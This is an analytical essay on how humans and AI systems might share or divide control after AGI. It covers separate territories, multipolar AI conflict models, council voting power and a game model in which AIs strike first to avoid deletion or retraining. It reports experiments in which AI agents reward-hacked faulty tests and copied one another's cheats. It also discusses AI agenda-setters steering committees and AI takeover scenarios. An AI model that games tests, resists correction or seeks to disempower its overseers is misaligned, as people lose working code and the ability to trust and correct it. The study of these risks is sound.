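Some people would accept autonomy under a superior power. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* reports a talk in which Richard Ngo suggested the relationship between parents and children as a model for coexistence between beings of very unequal power. The comparison fits a kindly ruler, but children grow up and can leave home. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined many communities living by their own rules, with everyone free to move between them. *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?* (Ramsahoye, 2026) revisits his idea for a world with AGI. But somebody has to enforce the right to leave, and a party that can enforce it against every community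 is itself a superior power.

A separate territory can also be a step towards ruling everything. Carvalho retells an episode of the animated series *Love, Death & Robots* in which a superintelligent yogurt offers to solve America's problems in exchange for a hundred-year lease on Ohio, and threatens to share its knowledge with China if refused. The government agrees. The yogurt later gives it a plan for paying off the national debt and warns that any deviation will wreck the world economy. The government deviates, the economy collapses, and the yogurt, which had foreseen all of this, demands supreme executive power in return for a rescue. Carvalho thinks the yogurt is best read as the human elite that will control AI, but the story also applies to AI systems. Giving the yogurt its own territory did not protect the rest of the country, because the government had come to depend on its advice.

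### What a border can't keep out

Missiles, drones and cyberattacks cross borders, and some weapons would threaten only one side. An engineered disease could kill everyone in the human territory and leave every computer in the AI territory running. Humans could attack the AI territory's electricity supply, but they would probably need electricity to do it.

Pollution would also harm humans more than AI systems, which don't breathe or eat crops. Even a clean AI economy could overheat the planet if it grew large enough. Humanity uses energy at a rate of roughly 20 terawatts, and nearly all of it ends up as heat. If an AI territory ran fusion plants that produced a hundred times as much, the heat would come to nearly 4 watts for each square metre of the Earth's surface, about the same warming effect as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. The AI systems would have some reason to stop before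 then, because computers need cooling, but they might run well at temperatures too high for wheat.

Migration would work differently for humans and AI systems. People might want to move to the AI territory for its medicine or wealth, and would then live under a government in which they had no vote. An AI system can send a copy of itself abroad in minutes, so a human government could find it very hard to know whether the software in its hospitals was controlled by the hospitals or by the AI territory.

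Trade might be the main benefit of having an AI neighbour, but it might also be the easiest way for the human territory to lose its independence. If the AI territory sold medicines and machinery at a tenth of the local price, human factories would close. After twenty years, an embargo could do as much damage as an invasion. The human territory could subsidise its own factories to keep them open, but it would be paying every year to protect itself against an embargo that might never happen.

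Giving humans the Earth and AI systems the rest of space would let AI systems expand without polluting the air, but it would give them almost all the energy and raw material in the solar system. The Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light. The AI systems would also be in a position to bombard the planet from space. Even if both sides thought the division fair when they agreed to it, it could leave humans helpless within a few generations.

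### Many AI neighbours or one

Humans may be safer if several AI powers exist beyond their border. *The Polarity Problem*, by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, argues for this with a thought experiment. Suppose each new superintelligence has a 10% chance of being aligned with humanity. If one defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a friendly ruler, but if a large population survives, about a tenth of it will be on humanity's side. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think humans should prefer the large population.

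Whether the argument holds depends on how many aligned AI powers humans would need. If each of 20 independent powers has a 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 88%, and the chance of at least two is 61%. But if humans needed a quarter of the powers to be aligned, their chance of getting five or more would be only about 4%, which is worse than the 10% chance that a single ruler would be aligned. Adding powers makes the aligned share more predictable but doesn't raise its expected value. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that humanity would need a "critical mass" of aligned AI systems, but they don't say how large.

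The calculation also assumes that each AI's alignment is independent of the others'. If all 20 powers descended from one company's model, or if their developers all used the same flawed training method, they would tend to all be friendly or all be hostile. In the extreme case, where their alignment is perfectly correlated, the chance that at least one is aligned falls back to 10%, and humans gain nothing from having more of them.

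The other advantage Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein see in having several powers is that humans could join a coalition as minor partners, and a territory would help with this too. People scattered through an AI-run economy would have little to bargain with, while a human state could offer minerals, launch sites or radar sites, and could refuse them to its allies' enemies. These assets would probably lose value as the AI powers got more of what they needed from space, so a human territory would do best to join a coalition early.

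More neighbours also mean more possible wars. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that humanity could become a "civilian casualty" of a long conflict between AI systems. On balance they still prefer a world with several powers, but only tentatively. Neutrality would do little to protect a human territory, since the fallout from a war between two AI neighbours wouldn't stop at its border.

### When one AI power defeats the others

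Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also modelled whether several AI powers would survive. In the simplest version, one of two AI systems starts developing before the other. Once the leader is capable enough, it prepares an attack that would permanently disable its rival. The rival prepares a defence that would permanently protect it. Both powers survive if the defence comes first; otherwise only the leader does.

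The model needs three lengths of time. Attack time (AT) is how long the leader takes to plan and carry out its attack, defence time (DT) is how long the rival takes to protect itself, and lag time (LT) is how far behind the rival started. The leader prevails if

AT < LT + DT

In the model, both AIs take the same time to become capable, so this time doesn't affect the outcome. An attacker can therefore win even if attacking is slower than defending, as long as its head start makes up the difference.

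Suppose an attack takes 100 days, defence takes 50, and the rival is 51 days behind the leader. Counting from the day the leader becomes capable, the leader strikes on day 100, but the rival's defence would not be ready until day 101, so the leader wins and the world has a single AI power.

If both sides had less computing power, so that attack and defence each took 50% longer, attack would take 150 days and defence 75, while the lag would still be 51. The rival's defence would be ready on day 126, 24 days before the attack, and two powers would survive. The shortage would slow both sides by the same proportion, but it would help the rival because the leader's task was longer to begin with and so would be delayed by more days.

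Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suspect that real conditions favour a single winner. If lag time alone is longer than attack time, the leader strikes before its rival becomes capable. If defence takes longer than attack, the leader wins even without a head start. They think both conditions are fairly likely to hold. In cybersecurity, an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed, so the defender has to find nearly all of them, though this advantage may shrink when defenders spend heavily. In their example, someone expects the lag to last months and attacks to take days, and this person's estimates imply at least a 92% chance of a single winner.

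In the paper's simplest model, the outcome judged safer for humans is often unlikely. Much of the paper is about ways to make it more likely. Developers could find and fix flaws in their AI systems in advance, which would give defenders a head start, and governments could limit the computing power that any AI can access.

### Assumptions behind the model

The simplest version assumes that there are only two AI systems, both know which is ahead, the leader always attacks and the other always defends. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein relax all four assumptions, and the prospects for a world with several powers improve. An AI that isn't sure it is ahead has more reason to defend itself, because a rival may already be preparing to strike it. Each additional rival gives an attacker one more opponent to beat, and if the rivals have different weaknesses, one method won't work on all of them.

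An AI that can choose whether to attack will also consider how bad failure would be. Suppose it values victory at 100, peace at 60 and a failed attack at 40. It attacks if its chance of success is above one in three. If other powers would punish a failed attack so harshly that the AI valued that outcome at 0, it would need a chance above three in five. A human territory could add a little to that punishment by joining an embargo, which is perhaps the most practical way for it to act as a minor partner.

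The analysis assumes throughout that there is one round of conflict, that each side chooses without knowing the other's choice, that the three times determine the result without luck, and that the two sides never reach a bargain. The last assumption is the most important, because war wastes resources and rational enemies therefore usually have something to gain from a deal. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reply that the weaker AI would have no reason to make concessions, since the stronger one could accept them and attack anyway. If trade or some means of enforcing promises changed that, agreements might replace force, and more powers would survive.

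Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein don't think the model fits a conflict between AI systems and humans. In their view, humanity has no lag time, and defeating it would be more like a conventional war than a cyberattack. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein instead uses a bargaining model for that conflict and argues that the two sides would be especially likely to misjudge each other, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and AI systems are hard to interpret. Goldstein also argues that they would have trouble committing to a deal.

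The model still matters to the human side of Case C because it describes a contest among the human territory's neighbours. If one AI power disables the rest, the human territory may lose its independence without fighting anyone and survive only as a region under that power.

### Does rivalry make states neglect their citizens?

A human territory that survives might still become a worse place to live. In *Anarchy as Architect* (International Studies Quarterly, 2024), the political scientist Morgan MacInnes and colleagues, including the AI governance researcher Allan Dafoe, argue that competition sometimes forces states to treat their own citizens badly.

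In notes titled *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, Schaeffer (2025) reports the argument that a society's institutions affect both how well its people live and how well it competes with other societies, so competition selects among institutions over time. If a new technology gives an advantage to institutions that limit people's welfare, those institutions spread, even if the technology looks harmless. Kulveit and colleagues quote the researchers' summary that "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people."

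Schaeffer couldn't tell whether the talk was "full of platitudes or is clearly wrong". Each step of the argument does sound obvious, and the dispute is over how strong the competition is and which institutions it rewards. Competition may have rewarded decent institutions for much of modern history, because states needed motivated soldiers. MacInnes and Dafoe's argument is most worrying for a world where armies and factories no longer need people.

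Farming is a clear case of a useful technology that spread while making people worse off. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, as Assadi recounts in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*. But they got more food from each piece of land, so their populations grew and they tended to win fights over territory. Although hunter-gatherers had held separate territories, over thousands of years they had to move away, die out or take up farming.

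Liam Patell, of the research organisation GovAI, spoke straight after MacInnes. *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, written by one of the organisers, calls the talk a "direct rebuttal". Patell used evolutionary game theory, the study of which strategies survive as successful ones spread, to argue that if only two states compete, there is an equilibrium in which their citizens keep their welfare.

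Two states might restrain each other, as a simple example that isn't Patell's own model shows. Each state spends 40 on welfare and 60 on arms. If one moves 20 from welfare to arms, it leads by 80 to 60 until the other does the same. Then neither is safer than before, and both have halved their welfare budgets. Two governments that foresee this have a good reason not to start. With thirty states, each would have to worry about whichever of the other twenty-nine was most willing to cut welfare for arms.

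One human territory beside one AI territory looks like Patell's case, but restraint works in that case because both sides would lose something they care about. An AI territory has no pensioners and may have no citizens at all, so it could move its whole budget to arms without anyone there going hungry. It would have a reason to hold back only if it wanted to spend its resources on something other than power. Patell's result is also less reassuring for humans if there are many AI powers, which is the situation Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend.

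### Can humane societies keep up?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked a broader version of this question at the same workshop and in a longer talk that month. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, Carlsmith (2025) separates two problems that people often confuse. The first is an arms race, which leaves everybody worse off than if they had all stopped, so everybody has a reason to coordinate. The second, harder problem is that some goals may be better suited to winning than others.

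Carlsmith starts from the strategy-stealing assumption, the idea that agents with good aims can copy whatever works for their rivals. His example pits a utilitarian, who wants as much wellbeing as possible, against an AI that wants only paperclips. The two can gather resources in exactly the same way and differ only in how they use them at the end. Neither wants to waste its resources, so they could also agree not to.

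Dividing territory fails against what Carlsmith calls locusts, agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A locust might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner, while the paperclip maker would rather turn that galaxy into paperclips. Locusts also like building weapons, so nobody can offer them a deal to stop. Carlsmith admits that he chose the example to make the problem hard, and no such agents exist today. But he thinks competition may push ordinary agents in that direction by rewarding those that come to want power for its own sake.

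A human territory would also be handicapped by having to protect frail biological bodies, and perhaps by refusing to lie or exploit anybody. Carlsmith also says that human labour won't be competitive once AI can do everything people do, though he thinks human values might still compete if AI systems did the work on people's behalf. In Case C, a human territory could therefore keep up only by letting AI systems run its economy, which would create the problems of Case A inside its border.

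Suppose a human territory and an AI territory start with equal economies, and each 100 they invest adds 20 a year to output. The humans spend 60% of their output on living and 10% on arms, and invest the remaining 30%, so their economy grows by 6% a year. The AI systems spend 10% on upkeep and 10% on arms, and invest 80%, so theirs grows by 16%. After 20 years the AI economy and its arms budget are both about six times the size of the humans'. A human territory that could hold out against an enemy spending five times as much on arms would be safe for about 18 years. If it could hold out against ten times as much, it would be safe for less than 26 years.

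Real growth would slow as each side ran out of land and energy, so it matters a lot who gets the resources in space. Assadi describes an extreme case in which settlers who use all their resources to make more settlers gradually outcompete those who don't.

Defenders might still have a lasting advantage. One commenter on Carlsmith's transcript puts the chance of this in space at about 80%, because targets are so far away that whoever arrives first can protect them with few resources. But the commenter adds that the most efficient structures in space may be too large to dodge an attack. Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people are about space warfare, which seems reasonable because nobody has fought a war of this kind.

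Carlsmith isn't sure that a world of locusts would be worthless, since they would need to be intelligent and might be conscious. In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), a talk at the follow-up workshop, Beren Millidge asks how human values might survive among many competing AI systems. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *When does competition lead to recognisable values*, takes parts of the talk to suggest that competition might favour things like friendship, love and democracy even after AGI, and disagrees, partly because AI systems can merge and copy themselves. Even if competition does favour these things, a human territory might gain little. AI systems could be friendly and democratic among themselves and still ignore the humans in a neighbouring territory, much as human democracies have often ignored weaker neighbours.

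Assadi names three conditions that could stop competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, and a strong advantage for defenders. If each had an even chance of holding when the ones before it had failed, there would be a one in eight chance that none held. Competition doesn't always win quickly. Assadi notes that many countries restrict nuclear power at some cost to their economies, but he suspects that their freedom to do so may depend on today's unusual wealth and fast technological change.

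Of the three, only a strong defensive advantage would protect a human territory without its neighbours' cooperation. Coordination requires an agreement that the AI side would keep. Under a world government, the territories would be regions of a superior power. Carlsmith's remedy for locusts is to ban them and perhaps to limit growth, settlement in space and the building of weapons. He finds this remedy frightening, and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that they couldn't overthrow him. It raises the same difficulty as a world government, because whoever enforced such limits on an AI territory would need the power to overrule it, and could very likely overrule the humans too.

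## How could many humans and AI systems share the same decisions?

Humans whose territory can't keep pace with an AI neighbour might prefer a vote in that neighbour's decisions. In Case D, the shared council, they give up their own domain in return for a say in everything. The value of that say depends only partly on how many seats they get.

### One or many on each side

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, sort the ways humans hand tasks to AI systems by how many human stakeholders and how many AI systems are involved. A human stakeholder can be a person or an institution united enough to act like one.

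| | One AI system | Several AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| **One human stakeholder** | A shopkeeper whose AI system orders the stock | A firm that runs a fleet of AI agents |
| **Several human stakeholders** | Two countries that own one AI system together | Many firms and states, each with AI agents that deal with one another |

In 2020, most research on catastrophic risks from AI dealt with one human stakeholder and one AI system. Critch and Krueger doubt that the world would stay that way for long. Once one person can delegate effectively to a powerful AI system, outsiders will want a share of it, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators can also sell copies, and rivals will try to build their own. Each of these adds stakeholders or systems, pushing the world towards having many of both.

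Case D belongs in that bottom right cell, but some of its members are AI systems that set goals themselves. In the grid, humans delegate tasks to AI systems, which never have a vote of their own. For example, five ministries that each send an AI agent to negotiate for them would fit the cell, even though no AI system would hold a share of control.

### Keys that several parties must turn

The simplest way to share control over a machine is to make it run only when several people have entered their passwords. Secure multi-party computation is a more general method that lets several parties compute a result together without showing one another their inputs. Critch and Krueger worry that hackers could defeat a purely cryptographic arrangement, so they also suggest physically dividing the system. Each party would hold some components of a trained model, so nobody could run it alone.

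In one hypothetical example, two laboratories, Alpha and Beta, distrust each other's handling of a new technology. Alpha could give Beta some direct control over how Alpha uses it, in exchange for the same control over Beta's use. Neither would then need to race the other out of fear.

The parties also have to agree who can stop the system. Critch and Krueger mention shutdowns that need everyone's consent and shutdowns that any single party can order. Suppose ten parties oversee an AI system and act independently. Each has a 5% chance per year of wanting to stop it for no good reason, and an 80% chance of noticing a real fault. If any one of them can stop it, needless shutdowns will happen in about 40% of years. If all ten must agree, they will stop a faulty system only about 11% of the time. If any three can stop it, needless shutdowns will happen in about 1% of years, and the parties will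 almost never miss a real fault.

The three-key rule looks excellent because the ten parties make their mistakes separately. If five of them were copies of one AI model that always decided alike, needless shutdowns would rise from 1% of years to 5%, because a single error by that model would be enough to trigger a shutdown.

A key scheme can prove that a human key-holder consented, but the consent may mean little if the key-holder can't judge the request. Shutdown keys are also worth stealing, since whoever holds enough of them can threaten everyone who depends on the system. Critch and Krueger therefore argue for making access revocable and against building AI systems whose sudden shutdown would cause widespread harm.

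### Why 49 votes can be worth nothing

Most councils decide by voting. Suppose a council has 100 votes and needs 51 to pass a motion. Humans hold 49 votes and always vote together, and two blocs of AI members hold 26 and 25. Humans seem to have nearly half the control.

The usual way to measure each member's voting power is the Banzhaf power index. According to *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index*, it depends on the number of ways in which each voter can "swing" the outcome. To calculate it, you list every group of members that could pass a motion and, in each group, mark the members without whom it would lose. A member's share of power is its number of marks divided by the total number of marks.

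Together, the humans and the larger bloc have 75 votes, the humans and the smaller bloc have 74, and the two blocs have 51. Any two members can win, but each pair needs both of its members, so the three pairs give six marks. The group of all three adds none, because any one member could leave and the other two would still win. Each member has two of the six marks, or a third of the power, so the bloc with 25 votes is as powerful as the humans with 49.

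If the two blocs always vote together, they have 51 votes and can pass whatever they like. The humans' share then falls to zero, even though they have lost no votes.

Humans could instead ask for a veto. If the two blocs stay independent, a motion can be passed by the humans with either bloc, or by all three parties. The humans are necessary in all three of these groups, and each bloc is necessary in only one. If a party gets one mark for each group in which it is necessary, the humans have three of the five marks.

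| Rule and behaviour | Humans' share | AI blocs' share, together |
|---|---|---|
| No veto, blocs independent | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| No veto, blocs always agree | 0 | 1 |
| Human veto, blocs independent | 3/5 | 2/5 |
| Human veto, blocs always agree | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A small change in seats can greatly change who holds power. If one vote moved from the smaller bloc to the humans, the blocs could no longer pass anything without the humans, who would have three-fifths of the power without any formal veto. With one more vote, the humans would have all of it. Members can also have votes but no power. John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, used the index in 1965 to attack the voting rules of a county board in New York. By his figures, three of its six members held 5 of the 30 votes between them and could never change a result.

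A serious weakness of the index is that it treats every combination of votes as equally likely. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* argues that real elections don't behave like a series of coin tosses. Votes are usually correlated to some degree, as researchers have found on the US Supreme Court, in the European Union's Council of Ministers and at the United Nations.

How often the two AI blocs agree matters more to humans on a mixed council than the exact number of seats. Without a veto, the humans settle a motion only when the blocs disagree. That would be half of all motions if each bloc tossed a coin, but one in ten if the blocs agreed on nine motions in ten. Each bloc would still settle half of the motions in the second case, provided the humans' votes were unrelated to the blocs'. With a veto, the humans' share falls much less, from 75% of motions if the blocs toss coins to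 55% if they agree nine times in ten.

A veto lets the humans stop a motion they dislike, but they still need a bloc's support to pass one. The veto's value therefore depends on what happens when the council passes nothing. If last year's safety limits on an AI-run grid stay in force until the council changes them, the humans can keep those limits for as long as they like. If the limits lapse every December unless the council renews them, the blocs can end them by voting no, and the veto can't prevent it. Humans negotiating such a council should probably care more about these default rules than about two or three extra seats.

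### Do AI systems act independently?

The humans could have a third of the power or none, depending on how independently the AI blocs decide. No one has tested this on a real council, but there is now good evidence about AI agents that can see one another's work.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade agents to bypass tests or write code for particular test inputs, and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed or reporting the faulty test, or it could cheat by writing code that passed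 the test, for example by returning the wrong answer the test expected.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could open a shared record of their teammates' submitted code, which automatic checks had marked as accepted or rejected. Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said the system accepted code that passed the visible tests.

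Rejecting the cheat only partly deterred other agents. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. For accepted cheats, adding a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours, with no labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

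These results weaken the case for counting AI members as separate voters. The agents ran in separate sessions, and most would have followed the rule if they had worked alone, but seeing one another's work led them to act alike. The results also add to the doubts about Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's one-in-ten argument for many AI powers, because AI systems can become alike through contact as well as through shared training.

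The experiments provide much less evidence about whether AI members would side with one another against humans. The agents cast no votes and had no common interests to defend. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat acted as permission and showed agents a method that worked, neither of which is loyalty. In the first 14 experiments every agent ran on the same OpenAI model, so the agents resemble members of one bloc more than two rival blocs. All the tasks were programming problems, and in most experiments the researcher planted the first cheat.

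Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, was the one clear exception. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Two blocs that ran on different models might therefore make different decisions even if they read the same record. That is a reason to want blocs to use models from different developers, although Vaid notes that another team found an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI one.

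Contact can also make agents more honest. When an honest agent warned the team chat about an unlabelled cheat, 20% of agents cheated, but once the record had marked the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite the same warning. In another experiment without labels, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, while one warning cut this to 12 and two warnings to 2. A council could apply this by having members vote at the same time, before seeing each other's votes, and by hearing objections before it records a decision as a precedent. It could also test its blocs by giving them the same motions twice, once in isolation and once with the other bloc's votes in view, and comparing how often they agree.

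### One AI system with several owners

Parties can share control without voting if they jointly own one AI system that acts for all of them. They then have to decide how much it should favour each owner. An arrangement is Pareto optimal, or efficient, if no change could benefit one party without hurting another. The economist John Harsanyi showed that if the owners share the same beliefs, an efficient agent gives each owner's wishes a fixed weight and maximises the weighted total.

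*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) shows that giving each owner's interests a fixed weight stops being efficient when the owners disagree about facts. In its example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. An equal split gives each of them 20. But if the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each of them expects 0.9 × 30, or 27. Both prefer this bet to an equal split, but no robot with fixed weights can offer it.

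The general rule is that the weight of party *j*, after the AI system has observed a series of events, is proportional to

*w*ⱼ × *P*ⱼ(events)

where *w*ⱼ is the party's starting weight and *P*ⱼ is the probability that the party's beliefs gave to those events, taking the AI system's own actions as given. A party whose predictions come true gains weight, and one whose predictions fail loses it. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, apply the same theorem to contracts and treaties, which they expect to settle bets between the signatories whether or not anyone intended it.

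The effect builds up over time. Suppose that Alice and Bob also own a workshop, and each year an AI system decides who gets to use it. As with the cake, each of them values having it all year at 30, half the year at 20 and not at all at 0, and they start with equal weights. Alice thinks the price of steel has a 60% chance of rising in any year, while Bob thinks it has a 40% chance. The price doesn't affect what either of them wants from the workshop.

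Each rise multiplies Alice's weight relative to Bob's by 60/40, or 1.5, and each fall divides it by 1.5. While the weights are close, the AI system splits the year, because 20 + 20 is more than 30 + 0. Once Alice's weight passes two-thirds, it gives her the whole year. This happens as soon as the price has risen two more times than it has fallen, which brings her weight to 69%.

Both have reason to sign, because each expects the deal to be worth 23 on average in the tenth year, compared with 20 from an equal split. But suppose they are equally wrong, and the price is as likely to rise as to fall. Then there is a 75% chance that one of them has the workshop to themselves in the tenth year and the other has nothing. The deal is worth only about 16 to each on average, less than they would have got by splitting every year.

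So the agreement itself can move control from one owner to the other without anybody breaking it. An auditor who compared the AI system's decisions with the contract each year would find no fault. Better forecasting can cause this shift, as well as luck. If one of the owners is an AI party that each year gives 10% more probability than its human partners to what actually happens, its weight would rise from one half to 92% in 25 years. Humans who signed such a contract would be betting on their own forecasts against those of a party that might be very good at forecasting.

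Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a small version in which an agent moved around a grid with two goals, one for each of its two principals. Principal 1 believed that every move would succeed, and Principal 2 believed that each move had a one-in-five chance of slipping. The agent set off towards Principal 2's goal. After eight moves without a slip, an outcome about six times as likely under Principal 1's beliefs as under Principal 2's, it turned round and headed for Principal 1's goal. In a second run, the first move slipped. Principal 1 had given this no chance, so Principal 1's weight in the agent's decisions dropped to zero permanently.

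Desai and colleagues also estimated how the losing principal would see its prospects. In the first run, Principal 2 kept expecting a good result until the agent turned, when its expectations fell sharply. The losing party may get very little warning, and Desai and colleagues accept that it may then be tempted to end the cooperation.

Efficiency is a low bar, because a policy that serves one owner and ignores the other also counts as efficient. In comments that the conference published alongside the paper (NIPS 2018), one reviewer doubted that people would insist on efficiency, since they often prefer a fairer deal. That objection seems strong for a contract between humans and AI systems. Alice and Bob could agree that neither weight may fall below a minimum slightly above one-third, and the workshop would then stay evenly split forever. Each would expect to lose something, but neither could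 end up with nothing.

It is also unclear how an AI system would learn what its owners really believe. Another reviewer thought the rule discourages lying, because a party that reports false beliefs will predict badly and lose weight in the system's decisions. Critch is less sure and lists honest reporting among the unsolved problems. He adds that the theorem assumes the owners already know each other's beliefs and have chosen not to change their minds. If Bob has seen evidence that Alice hasn't, she should want to learn it before she bets against him, and might give up some weight for it.

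### Who writes the options

Votes and weights determine which option wins, but somebody must first decide which options the council considers and in what order. Suppose the council can afford one project. The humans, with 49 votes, prefer a hospital to a port and a port to a data centre. The larger AI bloc, with 26 votes, prefers the port, then the data centre, then the hospital. The smaller bloc, with 25 votes, prefers the data centre, then the hospital, then the port.

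Any two members make a majority, so the hospital beats the port, the port beats the data centre, and the data centre beats the hospital. Whoever sets the order of votes can therefore choose the winner. If the council first votes between the port and the data centre, the port wins and then loses to the hospital. If it first votes between the hospital and the port, the hospital wins and then loses to the data centre. An AI system that set the council's agenda could get any of the three results without having a vote.

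Members who anticipated this would vote differently. In the first of those sequences, both AI blocs would realise that choosing the port only leads to the hospital, and would back the data centre from the start. But the order of the votes would still determine the result. The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that when a decision has several dimensions, such as how much to spend and where, majority voting usually has no stable winner, and a well-chosen series of votes can lead to almost any outcome.

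An agenda-setter gains even more if the council can only accept a proposal or leave things as they are. Suppose a council spends 20 on computing and most members would like to spend 50. The agenda-setter wants to spend as much as possible, so it proposes 79. The majority would rather overshoot by 29 than fall short by 30, so it accepts. If spending had already been 40, the agenda-setter could have got just under 60 at most. An AI system that writes the proposals therefore has the most power when the present situation is bad, which is also when the council is most eager for a proposal.

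AI systems can also influence shared decisions less visibly, by giving advice. Critch and Krueger see good reasons for an AI system that serves a committee to model how its members deliberate. It could fill in details that the committee hadn't specified, and propose plans that members with different values would all accept. But they warn that the same model would make it easier to manipulate the committee's judgements, deliberately or not. A service that settles disagreements could push too hard for agreement and produce groupthink. And if a plan pleases everyone without resolving a factual dispute, members have less reason to find out who is right.

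Direct evidence of AI systems steering committees is scarce. Anthropic's study of its chatbot's users found that they seldom pushed back on advice, but they were individuals with personal problems, not committee members. Vaid's experiments suggest that framing strongly affects AI members. One OpenAI model copied an accepted cheat 86% of the time, but copied the same cheat 44% of the time when a note above the code admitted that the test was faulty. Humans could therefore have more influence than their votes suggest if they write the record that AI members read, as could AI systems that write briefings for humans.

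Critch and Krueger also want a committee that oversees an AI system to be able to discuss it in private. A member who suspects that the system should be shut down may hesitate to say so if the system could hear the proposal, survive the vote and then make shutdown harder. They suggest training AI systems to ignore private deliberations even if these leak, but admit that people might then fail to notice the leaks. The problem is worse on a mixed council, because the AI members are in the room. Human members would need the right to meet without them, to have their own advisers and drafters, and to put their own options to the vote. Without these rights, human members with 49 votes could choose only among proposals that AI members had written.

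## Would humans and AI systems keep a bargain that divides control?

The human members of a mixed council could demand the right to meet alone and to put their own options to a vote. The AI members might agree, then ignore the agreement once they no longer needed human votes. Charters and borders have the same weakness because they are also bargains, and a bargain lasts only while each party has a reason to keep it. Some bargains are self-enforcing, because both parties do better by keeping them even if nobody would punish a breach. Others need an outside enforcer, such as a court, that neither party can safely defy.

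Salib and Goldstein (2026), two of the people who proposed the A-corp, make the most detailed case that humans and AI systems could keep a bargain. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, they argue that humans and capable AI systems are likely to fight under today's laws, but that both sides would have good reason to live in peace if AI systems could make contracts, own property and sue.

### Why each side might strike first

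Salib and Goldstein consider AI systems whose goals conflict with people's and that can foresee what people will do. The systems are moderately powerful, meaning that humans can't reliably control them but the systems would run real risks in a fight. The law treats such a system as its developer's property, so the developer may delete or retrain it at will. The developer will usually want to, because a system whose goals overlap with the developer's by 40% is worth much less than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%. The AI system can foresee this, and it knows that the police would side with the developer.

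In the model, all humans are one player and all AIs are another. Each chooses once whether to attack or ignore the other. Attacking means permanently disempowering the other side, which for humans includes shutting the AIs down or retraining them. Ignoring means pursuing one's own goals and leaving the other side alone. The first number in each cell is what the AIs get, and the second is what the humans get.

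| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If the humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by ignoring them. If the humans ignore the AIs, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring the humans. Attacking is better for the AIs either way, and the same is true for the humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

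Salib and Goldstein invented the numbers, and only their order matters. The dilemma arises because a side gains more from a surprise attack than from peace. If defences were so good that a lone attacker ended up with less than 3,000, each side would leave the other alone as long as it expected the same in return. Salib and Goldstein focus on the dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve.

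Treating humanity as one player probably makes the human side look more careful than it would be. A company that shuts down a misaligned AI system keeps the benefit, while the risk of retaliation falls on everybody. The company might therefore attack when humanity as a whole would rather wait.

Threatening AI systems with punishment wouldn't help much, since a system that already expects its owner to delete it has nothing more to lose.

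### Why protection from harm is not enough

A law could forbid people to delete AI systems or change their goals without consent, but still let owners keep them working all day. Salib and Goldstein model this by supposing that obedient AIs get a payoff of 1,500 and the humans who exploit them get 3,500. The AIs would get only 1,000 by rebelling, and the humans would get only 3,000 by leaving the AIs alone, so on these figures the AIs obey, the humans keep exploiting them, and the law prevents a war.

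This peace lasts only while humans go on exploiting the AIs. If humans stopped and left the AIs alone, the AIs could get 5,000 by attacking.

Whether the law works also depends on the exact payoffs. It has to give the AIs more than 1,000, or they will rebel, and leave the humans more than 3,000, or they will have no reason to accept it. Both shares come out of the prize a lone attacker would win, which is 5,000 in this example, so the law can work only if that prize is above 4,000. Salib and Goldstein show that it fails at 3,999. If the prize is between 3,000 and 4,000, the two sides still face the dilemma, and no amount of protection can resolve it.

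AIs would also find a promise of legal protection hard to believe. Every improvement in how humans treat AIs reduces the humans' own share, so humans always have a reason to repeal the protections. AIs that expect a repeal face the original game again, where their best move is to attack.

### What future trade is worth

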